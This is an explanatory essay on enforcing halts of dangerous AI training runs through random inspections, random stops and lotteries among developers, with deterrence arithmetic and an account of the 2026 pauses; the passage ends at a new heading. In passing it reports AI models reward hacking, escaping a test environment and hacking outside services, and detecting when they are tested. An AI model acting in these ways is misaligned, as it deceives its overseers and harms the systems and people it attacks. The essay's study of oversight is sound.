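# Randomised checks and random stops for dangerous AI training runs

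## Why a promise to stop a training run is hard to keep

Random checks and random stops both use chance to hold AI developers to limits on dangerous training runs. In a random check, the time or target of an inspection is random, and a stop follows only if the inspectors find a violation. In a random stop, a random draw determines whether the run must halt, with the probability of a halt fixed in advance. Both are meant to address an old problem with promises, which is that a company or government may sincerely promise to halt a run that turns out to be dangerous, then prefer to continue when the time comes.

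### Training runs, pauses and halts

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. It often takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The developer (the company or state project carrying out the run) starts with a network whose weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. The chips then adjust the weights step by step until the network does well at its task. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are trained in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of writing and picks up its general abilities. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts. Developers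 start and stop these stages separately, and each can count as a run.

Developers don't write a model's abilities or habits into it by hand, so they find out what they have made by watching and testing it. Sometimes they see a warning sign during the run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in February 2026 it noticed a model in reinforcement learning writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It took this as a sign of reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task as intended. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect reward hacking until late in training.

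Other dangers surface only in tests. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI thought that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, roughly the power to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no person guiding each step. The company ran further evaluations before announcing on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet that threshold.

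A developer that sees such a warning can pause the run or halt it permanently. In a pause, it saves a copy of the weights, uses the chips for other work and later resumes from the saved copy, so it loses time. In a permanent halt, it loses both the computing it has paid for and whatever the finished model would have earned. Anthropic's response in February fell somewhere between the two. It threw away three days of training, went back to a copy from before the bad behaviour appeared, changed the tasks and resumed training. The large stops that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were all pauses or delays.

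### Why a sincere developer may carry on

A promise to stop is hard to keep partly because finishing a run costs less once most of the money has been spent. Suppose a run costs 100 in total and will earn 150 if it finishes, and the developer counts a serious danger from the finished model as a loss of 100 to itself. Before the start, going ahead with a dangerous run would mean a loss of 50 (150 − 100 − 100), so the developer's promise to stop is sincere. But if the danger appears after the developer has spent 90, finishing costs only 10 more and brings a gain of 40 (150 − 10 − 100), so the developer now wants to finish even though its values haven't changed.

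Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looked best at first is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. A loss of 100 may also be too high an estimate, since most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the developer.

Competition makes a promise to stop harder to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. LessWrong user RogerDearnaley gave illustrative numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company believes there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. By its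 own estimate, stopping alone would then be worse for everyone, even though going ahead would still carry a very large risk, a 20% chance of disaster.

This reasoning depends on the two percentages, and the company that wants to continue estimates them. The estimates also treat the rivals' speed as fixed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing leads the others to race too. If so, Anthropic is causing part of the danger it cites as a reason to continue.

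A promise to stop is also hard to keep because the evidence seldom settles whether a model is dangerous. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its policy, it reported that its models had clearly approached some of its danger thresholds, but it was unsure whether they had passed them. The models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

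Expensive rules make this worse. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance, discusses one justification for the new policy, which is that under the old one, declaring that a threshold had been reached would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Mistakes can also do damage. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training too long.

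### The commitment that Anthropic gave up

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. Many people thought Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, would bind the company in a similar way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

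On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic judges for itself whether either situation has arisen, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

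The change followed the policy's procedure, under which the chief executive and a designated officer propose amendments and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a body of trustees meant to guard the company's mission. No outsider could veto the change. A board member defended the move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

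People disagree about how far the old policy ever bound Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change from inside the company, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the document and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Both can be right, because employees can believe in a commitment that the board remains free to amend.

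Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, at a cost the business could bear. The promise worked while it was affordable, but the company withdrew it before the expensive requirements took effect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, thezvi still thought it better to drop a commitment openly than to break it silently later.

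### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI's stop began with the Hugging Face hack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller experiments continued. OpenAI later reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

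OpenAI therefore decided on the stop, wrote the conditions for ending it and judged when it had met them. It brought in outsiders to examine the hack. Redwood Research, a safety research group, studied the models' behaviour afterwards, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to review the incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But OpenAI named no outside body in either of its statements as having confirmed the pause or approved the restart.

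The episode is also some evidence in favour of written promises. OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow down Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and the company did so. It also adopted a rule for ambiguous evidence. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But the rule covers a particular activity that staff can soon restart, and pausing it is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a run worth months of work.

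Anthropic's statements that month show that "pause" can mean different things. In mid-August it maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused the higher-risk parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built an automated detector for these training tasks, similar to one that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. Most of the training had resumed by then, and some high-risk tasks were waiting for manual review.

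Here too, Anthropic set the terms. It gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems, which had come to light in July. The agreement did not include an audit of the pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

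### The delay to January and the proposed legal wait

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment (making the model behave as intended) and protection against theft of the weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News noted that smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time.

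In terms of money already spent, this was the easiest moment to stop, since the run had not begun. Outsiders could also hardly see the stop. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can observe the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

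There is some evidence against that suspicion. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the otherwise scornful Tech Trenches article accepts that the company delayed something. But Fist, Khan and colleagues found in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that most information about how companies automate AI research, and how they manage the risks, is not subject to any disclosure requirement.

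Amodei also writes in his essay that he believes AI can be built safely, and promises that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei expects that he would notice if that changed and then act on it. Ambiguous evidence makes it hard to notice, and competition and financial incentives make it hard to act.

Amodei wants a law for the whole industry. UA.News reports that it would include a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. There would be narrow exceptions for safety work, and a government agency could extend the wait considerably. Anthropic is meanwhile trying a 14-day version on itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

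The waiting period would begin after a training run ends and delay the use of the finished model in making the next one, so it would not stop the run itself. A separate part of the proposal comes closer to a compulsory stop, as it would forbid training models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Still, unlike the voluntary pauses, the waiting period would bind every American developer at once, and it would run by the calendar, so nobody would have to prove danger for it to begin. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's, who could check compliance.

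A binding American law has poor prospects for now. An AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that is within reach in the Congress elected in November. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which Wiblin considers very hard at today's level of concern. An American law also would not bind Chinese developers. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the idea an attempt to curb China's AI development.

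A calendar avoids disputes about evidence by treating every new model alike, harmless or dangerous. A random draw with odds fixed in advance could also avoid them, because it could order a stop without anyone having to prove how dangerous the run is. A developer might accept a small probability of losing a run even if it would never accept a certain loss. Making the developer obey the draw would still require some legal or technical means, and the draw will sometimes halt a harmless run and let a dangerous one finish. Can a random draw make a stop more credible, and what are the drawbacks?

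## What can be left to chance: the check, the stop, or who must stop

A random draw can determine when and where inspectors look, whether a run must halt, or which of several developers must pause. An imaginary run makes these designs easier to compare. A developer plans to train a model for twelve weeks on 20 clusters of chips. It has signed an agreement not to train the model on hacking tasks outside a sealed test environment. An outside body, the verifier, has the right to inspect the run and to confirm that it has stopped. If the developer cheats, it will do so on one of the 20 clusters.

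### Random checks

Suppose the agreement uses random checks. Before the run starts, the verifier secretly draws three dates from the run's twelve weeks and, for each date, eight of the 20 clusters. On the first date, inspectors arrive unannounced and read the training tasks and logs on those eight clusters. If they find hacking tasks that belong in the sealed environment, the run stops for certain. Otherwise it continues, and the inspectors return on the next date. Unless the inspectors make a mistake, a developer that keeps to the agreement always finishes its run.

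*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out the odds for a similar case, an auditor who samples a company's data-protection controls. If inspectors who look at the right cluster notice the violation 80% of the time, one visit catches it with probability 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32, and three visits with probability 1 − (1 − 0.32)³ ≈ 0.69. The 0.69 figure applies if the violation lasts for all twelve weeks. If a developer cheats for only three of them, the violation may well fall between visits, and the chance of catching it drops to about 22%.

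The dates have to be secret because a developer that knew them would schedule the forbidden tasks around them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar reason for auditing groups of AI agents partly at random. If audits only follow warning signs, the agents may learn to behave well only when they expect an audit.

Game theorists call this contest an inspection game. Suppose a visit costs the verifier 1, and catching a violation is worth 20 to it. If the developer never cheated, every visit would waste money and the verifier would stop visiting. The developer would then gain by cheating, which would make visits worthwhile again. The two sides reach a stable outcome only when neither can predict the other. If a visit always catches a cheat, the developer cheats one time in 20 in that outcome, just often enough to make a visit worth its cost.

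A harsher penalty therefore lets the verifier visit less often, but the rate of cheating stays at one in 20 because it depends only on the verifier's own costs and rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes this when applying the game to an AI model whose work another model audits. In laboratory experiments, harsher punishment did lead to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to it more than predicted.

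The paradox arises because the verifier decides each time whether a visit is worth the money. A verifier can make cheating unprofitable throughout if it commits in advance to a fixed rate of visits and keeps paying for them after years of finding nothing. So the verifier, too, has to make a commitment that it will later want to break.

If inspectors were permanent, a developer would have no inspection date to guess. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and read-only access to messages, work logs and code. A developer couldn't wait for them to leave before breaking the rules, but it would have to let a rival country's staff read its messages.

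Whether inspectors visit or stay on site, stopping a run still requires evidence that the developer broke a rule. A run that is dangerous in a way the rules don't mention will pass every inspection. Random checks therefore suit rules whose breach leaves clear traces, such as a ban on certain training tasks. They help much less with ambiguous test results like those Anthropic ran into with its danger thresholds.

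### Random stops

A random stop doesn't require anyone to find anything wrong. Suppose the imaginary run enters a draw every Monday, with a 1% chance of a halt each time. Over twelve weeks the stop probability, written *s*, is 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%. If the week-eight draw results in a halt, the developer must shut the run down and give up the saved copies of the weights, even if the run was harmless. A risky run will finish if none of the twelve draws halts it.

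The rate can be flat, as here, or it can rise after a flag (a warning sign such as a failed test). Suppose the model does alarmingly well on a test of hacking ability at the end of week six, and the agreement raises the weekly chance of a halt from 1% to 10%. Over the remaining six draws, the run then has a 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% chance of being halted, compared with about 6% without the flag.

Because the test result only has to change the odds of a pause, it matters less if people disagree about what the result means. A developer also has less reason to hide a bad result that raises those odds than one that makes a pause certain, though it would still prefer not to be flagged. How high the odds need to be depends on what the developer gains by finishing the run and loses by being stopped.

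A single draw before the run starts wastes no computing, but it can't respond to what happens during training. A draw in the last week can waste almost all the money spent on the run, and it comes when the developer has most reason to evade it.

Developers would also adapt to how the agreement schedules draws. If there is one draw per run, a developer can do more training in each run. If there is one draw per week, it can double its chips, finish in six weeks instead of twelve, and cut the probability of being stopped from 11% to 6%. Holding a draw after each fixed amount of computing would close both loopholes.

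A surprise inspection that temporarily halts a run is a random check rather than a random stop if the agreement orders a lasting stop only when inspectors find a violation. For example, inspectors might pick a date at random and make the developer freeze its chips for a week while they copy the logs. The freeze is a side effect of the check. It delays honest developers and cheats alike, so it gives neither a reason to follow the rules.

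That classification depends on the delay being short. If each inspection froze the run for six weeks, a delay that Amodei called very substantial, the visit itself would hurt an honest developer more than anything the inspectors might find. The inspection would then work as a temporary random stop, even if the agreement defined it as a check. The two designs differ in how much a developer that has followed every rule can lose through the draw alone.

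### Lots among developers

A lottery picks one developer out of a group. Suppose five companies have runs like the imaginary one, and a draw picks one of them every three months. The agreement may require that company to pause its training for twelve weeks while the others continue, or only to admit auditors, who halt the run if they find a violation. A lottery for audits is a random check whose target is a whole company, and a lottery for pauses is a random stop that ends after a set time.

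Drawing lots among the five companies halts exactly one each quarter. If each company instead faced its own separate 20% chance of a pause, nobody would pause in about 33% of quarters, and two or more would pause together in about 26%. Halting one company at a time is also convenient for a verifier that has enough inspectors for only one full audit a quarter.

The organisers have to decide whether a company that has paused can be picked again before every other company has had a turn. If it can't, it knows it's safe for a while, and the last company left knows that it's next. If it can, no company can rule out being picked in the next draw. But then a company has a 59% chance of at least one pause in a year, and the draw may pick the same one twice in a row.

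The lottery can also be weighted by evidence. If a flagged company holds three tickets and the other four hold one each, the flagged company has a 3/7, or 43%, chance of being drawn, and each of the others has a 14% chance.

Competition is the problem with choosing by lot who must pause. Before the draw, every company bears the same risk, so all five might sign. Afterwards, one company has to pause while its four rivals gain twelve weeks on it, which gives it a strong reason to leave the agreement. The loss would be even more serious between countries. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A twelve-week pause would erase between a third and three quarters of that lead.

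### Stops that follow a fixed rule

Most published plans for halting AI training use no randomness. They set a condition and require a stop every time a run meets it.

Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment explains one family of such rules, which he calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay its work until it does. In his main example, the capability (the "tripwire") is coaching a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. If it can't store the model that securely, it shouldn't keep it.

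People who think such a model is imminent can sign a commitment like this, and so can people who think it is decades away, because they expect it to require little beyond the testing. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was an if-then commitment, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share.

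An if-then commitment binds one company, so its rivals can carry on. To close that gap, *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that one model's failed test should stop similar work everywhere. In the imaginary run, the failed hacking test in week six would halt the run, the release of similar models and the publication of related research. The other developers would learn of the failure and pause their own similar models. Investigators would then work out what went wrong, and training would resume once the model passed a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that triggered the pause.

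They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power.

| Version | Who tests the models | What makes a developer pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract among developers, with penalties | The developers together |
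| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | An agreement with the auditor, who monitors compliance | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | Law, with fines from a regulator | The regulator |

The pauses of August 2026 were voluntary and, so far as the companies disclosed, each company acted alone. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that Anthropic had urged the top labs in June to consider a coordinated pause. A contract to pause would be stronger, but Alaga and Schuett note that a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. Such a contract might also break antitrust law.

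They find the mutual auditor especially promising. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Response to coordinated pausing*, argues that auditors would compete for clients by going easy on them, and that an auditor who ordered a pause could face long lawsuits over lost profits. A single auditor for the whole industry would not have to compete for clients, but it could still face the lawsuits.

Mandatory pauses need a law that the United States doesn't have. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that Congress has not created a federal power to stop AI systems, that the president declined to create one in this year's executive order on AI, and that state laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to interrupt a system.

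All four versions leave open what counts as failing the tests. Alaga and Schuett call this danger threshold one of the most important and difficult parts of the scheme, but they don't propose one. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that principle doesn't specify how dangerous is sufficient.

#### Limits on computing

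Other proposals limit the amount of computing instead of relying on tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block any training run above a fixed number of calculations. It rejects tests as the main trigger because they can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought to look for. It notes that regulatory proposals often mention limits of 10²⁵ calculations for a run and 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach the limit for a run in about 28 hours.

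They would enforce the cap with hardware that will not exceed it, a chip registry and checks on chip buyers. Experts would also revise the cap often, since better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar regime, in which states ban training above a threshold and restrict research that would make the threshold useless, such as work on spreading a run across many sites. A working paper from October 2026 goes further, proposing to halt the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of its co-authors explain that supporters want factories to switch to chips that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones.

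Under a cap, the imaginary run can't start if it's too large, and if it's small enough, it can finish however badly the hacking test goes. Because a cap depends only on the run's size, it's much easier to enforce than a judgement about danger, but a developer can train right up to it without risking a stop. With a draw after each fixed amount of computing, every further stretch of training adds to the risk of a stop. However, a scheme of random stops would also need a threshold for which runs have to enter the draw, and developers would try to stay below that too.

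#### When the test is unreliable

A fixed rule with an unreliable test also produces unpredictable stops. Suppose the rule halts every run that the hacking test flags, and the test flags 80% of risky runs (its detection rate, *r*) and 10% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate, *f*). A developer starting a harmless run then faces a 10% chance that it will be halted, which looks much like a random stop.

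A test that makes mistakes is not a fair draw, because a developer or a model can influence the mistakes. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who run their own tests may, intentionally or not, run them so that their models stay below the threshold. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers found Astra, the OpenAI model behind the August pause, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Its good behaviour in a test therefore proved little. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

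Karnofsky suggests making a fixed rule more cautious by adding a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests show a model getting near the tripwire. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alarms is similarly cautious. It covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model, and the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Both measures catch more risky runs but also interrupt more harmless ones.

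A fixed rule is the extreme case of a random stop that depends on a flag, because it never halts an unflagged run and always halts a flagged one. A random stop can also use probabilities in between, such as the 6% and 47% in the earlier example.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also stop each other's training runs by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state close to a decisive lead in AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, and that this threat could keep all sides from seeking one. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The threatened attacks range from covert interference and hacking to strikes on data centres.

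If a rival state learned of the imaginary run and hacked its clusters in week eight, the developer would also face an unpredictable stop. But nobody would have agreed to the attack or fixed its probability. The odds would depend on what the rival could see, whether it dared to act and how well the attack worked, and both governments might misjudge them.

Sabotage may not stop the run for long, either. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers watch their runs closely and can go back to a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have. MIRI also doubts that rivals could agree on a red line or see when someone had crossed it. Hendrycks's example, thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, would leave very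 little time to react. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that it would be hard to tell who had carried out an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. If they are right, threats of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone recommends them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see deterrence only as a possible supplement to international cooperation.

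MIRI argues in its critique that governments are often averse to risk, so a high enough chance of losing a huge investment could deter a state even if the average payoff still favoured going ahead. It adds that fear of losing the race could push leaders to go ahead anyway. The same reasoning applies to random stops, and an agreed draw would have the advantage that everyone knows the odds.

### Who has proposed a random stop for AI

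Apart from an argument that rests on quantum branching, nobody seems to have published a proposal in which a random draw halts an AI training run or picks the developer that must pause. Searches up to early December 2026 for terms such as "random halt", "stop lottery", "probabilistic pause" and "sortition" (choosing by lot) turned up no others.

The plans that come closest are all fixed rules. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares six ways to slow a leading AI company by limiting how it may use its computing. One rule pauses research on improving the models and gives the freed chips to safety work. The regulator has to choose a rule before it knows how much the safety work will achieve, so it looks for promises that hold in every case it can't rule out, without using a random draw. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, among other options, that companies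 use a model for AI research only once it is perhaps nine months old.

The nearest informal suggestion is in *bmc's shortform*, a LessWrong post. Developers would announce each large run's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, and halt any run whose loss fell more than 5% below the best announced figure. A run that had not started from random weights would have to halt on reaching the best announced figure. The hope is that with random starting weights, unwanted goals would develop anew in each model, so that a badly aligned AI might try something clumsy and fail, which would warn everyone. Only the starting weights are left to chance in this proposal, and a fixed rule decides when a run must stop.

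Published AI work uses chance only to choose what to check. The schemes for auditing AI agents at random, and for having one model audit another, concern how AI systems behave as they work, not whether a company may continue training. The case for random stops therefore has to draw on the theory of inspections and penalties and on experience from other fields.

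## How likely a stop must be to deter a risky run

A developer that starts a run which a draw may halt is taking a gamble. Let G be what it gains if the run finishes, after paying for the computing, and K what it loses if the draw halts the run for good. K includes the wasted computing and any fine or other penalty. Both compare the outcome with never having started. With a stop probability of s, the developer gains G with probability 1 − s and loses K with probability s, so starting doesn't pay if

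(1 − s)G < sK.

Adding sG to both sides and dividing by G + K gives the basic condition for deterrence:

s > G / (G + K).

Suppose a developer gains 10 by finishing a run and loses 5 if the run is halted. The probability of a stop must then be above 10/15, or about 0.67, to deter the run. If the developer would lose 40, perhaps because of a large fine, anything above 10/50 = 0.2 is enough. This probability can build up over many draws. Over a year-long run, twelve independent monthly draws reach 0.67 if each has about an 8.8% chance of stopping the run, because 1 − 0.912¹² ≈ 0.67. To reach 0.2, each draw needs a chance of just under 1.9%.

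The 1% weekly draw gives an 11% chance of a stop over the hypothetical twelve-week run. That would deter a developer only if its loss from a halt were nearly eight times its gain from finishing.

The idea of deterring people with an expected penalty is best known from the economics of crime. In *Crime and punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) treated law enforcement as a choice of the chance of catching and convicting an offender, the size of the punishment, and its form. Designers of a random stop must likewise choose the probability of a stop, the size of the developer's loss, and its form, which could be a permanent halt, a pause or a fine.

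A heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of being stopped. A draw with chance s = 0.67 and penalty K = 5 deters the same run as one with s = 0.2 and K = 40, but the second halts far fewer runs. The two are exactly equivalent only for a developer that cares solely about its average outcome. The rare, heavy penalty will deter a developer more if it fears large losses, and less if it likes long shots. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth 25, a penalty of 40 deters no more than a penalty of 25, so the chance of a stop must be above 10/35, or about 0.29.

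### Which runs a flat draw deters

The condition gives a different threshold for each run. The table shows the stop probability needed when a halt always costs the developer 40.

| Gain from finishing (G) | Stop probability needed | Chance per draw, with twelve draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.8% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 9.9% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 18.1% |

A flat lottery that halts half of all runs would therefore deter only the runs worth less than 40. Failing to deter the most valuable runs is a serious weakness, because some of the abilities that make a model valuable, such as finding flaws in software or speeding up AI research, also make it dangerous.

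One remedy is to make the penalty grow with the gain. If the penalty were always four times the gain, a stop probability just above 0.2 would deter runs of every value. But the verifier would have to know the gain, and the developer would have good reason to understate it. The verifier could instead base the penalty on the amount of computing, which is easier to measure, though two runs of the same size can have very different expected gains.

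A developer undeterred by the draw may also try again after a halt. If each new run is the same gamble, the condition for starting stays the same, because repeating a losing bet doesn't make it worthwhile. But a developer that finds the gamble worthwhile can keep trying until it succeeds, which takes three attempts on average if the stop probability is 0.67. Unless the rules forbid a second attempt, a draw that fails to deter only delays the dangerous model and raises its cost.

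#### Why a pause is a weak deterrent

After a pause, the developer resumes the run and still collects G, but loses D because of the pause. The run's expected value is (1 − s)G + s(G − D), which simplifies to G − sD. This is negative only if sD is greater than G. If G = 10, the loss D must exceed 10 to deter the run even when a pause is certain, and must exceed 50 when the probability of a pause is 0.2.

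Suppose each month of delay costs the developer a tenth of the run's value. A six-week pause would then cost 15% of that value, so the developer would start the run even if it knew the pause was coming. If the probability of a stop were 0.67, the pause would have to last more than 15 months to deter the developer.

Delay alone will therefore rarely deter anyone, except in a close race, where even a short delay can make the developer lose its lead and D may be many times larger. Apart from deterrence, a pause can be useful because it gives the developer time to improve its safeguards.

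#### Why the odds must hold late in the run

The condition for deterrence also changes during the run. Suppose the run that costs 100 in computing and will earn 150 faces a single draw at the end, with no fine. Before the start, the developer stands to gain 50 or lose 100, so a stop probability above 0.33 deters it.

Now suppose the danger appears only after the developer has spent 90. Compared with giving up at once, finishing gains the developer 140 (150 − 10), while being stopped at random loses only the last 10. The developer will carry on unless the probability of a stop is above 140/150, or about 0.93. K no longer includes the money already spent, because the developer loses it either way.

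A fine still affects the developer's decision late in a run. With a fine of 270 on top of the wasted computing, the probability of a stop needed to deter the developer at that stage falls back to 0.33. If lost computing is the only penalty, a scheme can discourage developers from starting runs they know to be risky, but it does little about dangers they discover near the end.

### Why the verifier should announce its odds

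With random checks, the stop probability is the chance that inspectors find a violation and halt the run. In the three visits to the imaginary run, inspectors would catch a violation that lasts all twelve weeks 69% of the time, just enough to deter a developer with G = 10 and K = 5. They would catch a three-week violation only 22% of the time, so K would have to be more than 3.5 times G to deter the developer.

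These figures assume that the verifier makes the visits. If it decides each time whether a visit is worth the money, the inspection game leads to occasional visits and occasional cheating. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the solution for an inspector who notices a violation with probability λ during a visit. In the notation used here, the inspector visits with probability G / (λ(G + K)). Because only a share λ of visits to a cheat lead to a stop, the chance of a stop is exactly G / (G + K).

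So the inspector ends up at the threshold for deterrence, where a developer does equally well by cheating or complying, and the developer sometimes cheats.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* gives a similar ratio for one AI model auditing another. The equilibrium audit rate is the audited model's benefit from misbehaving, divided by the gap between its rewards for passing and failing an audit. This equilibrium is unstable, so two models in training will not generally settle there. The researchers therefore kept adjusting the rewards, which cut false answers on programming tests by up to 52%. The experiment used a small language model, so it is weak evidence of how a company would respond to inspectors.

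#### What commitment adds

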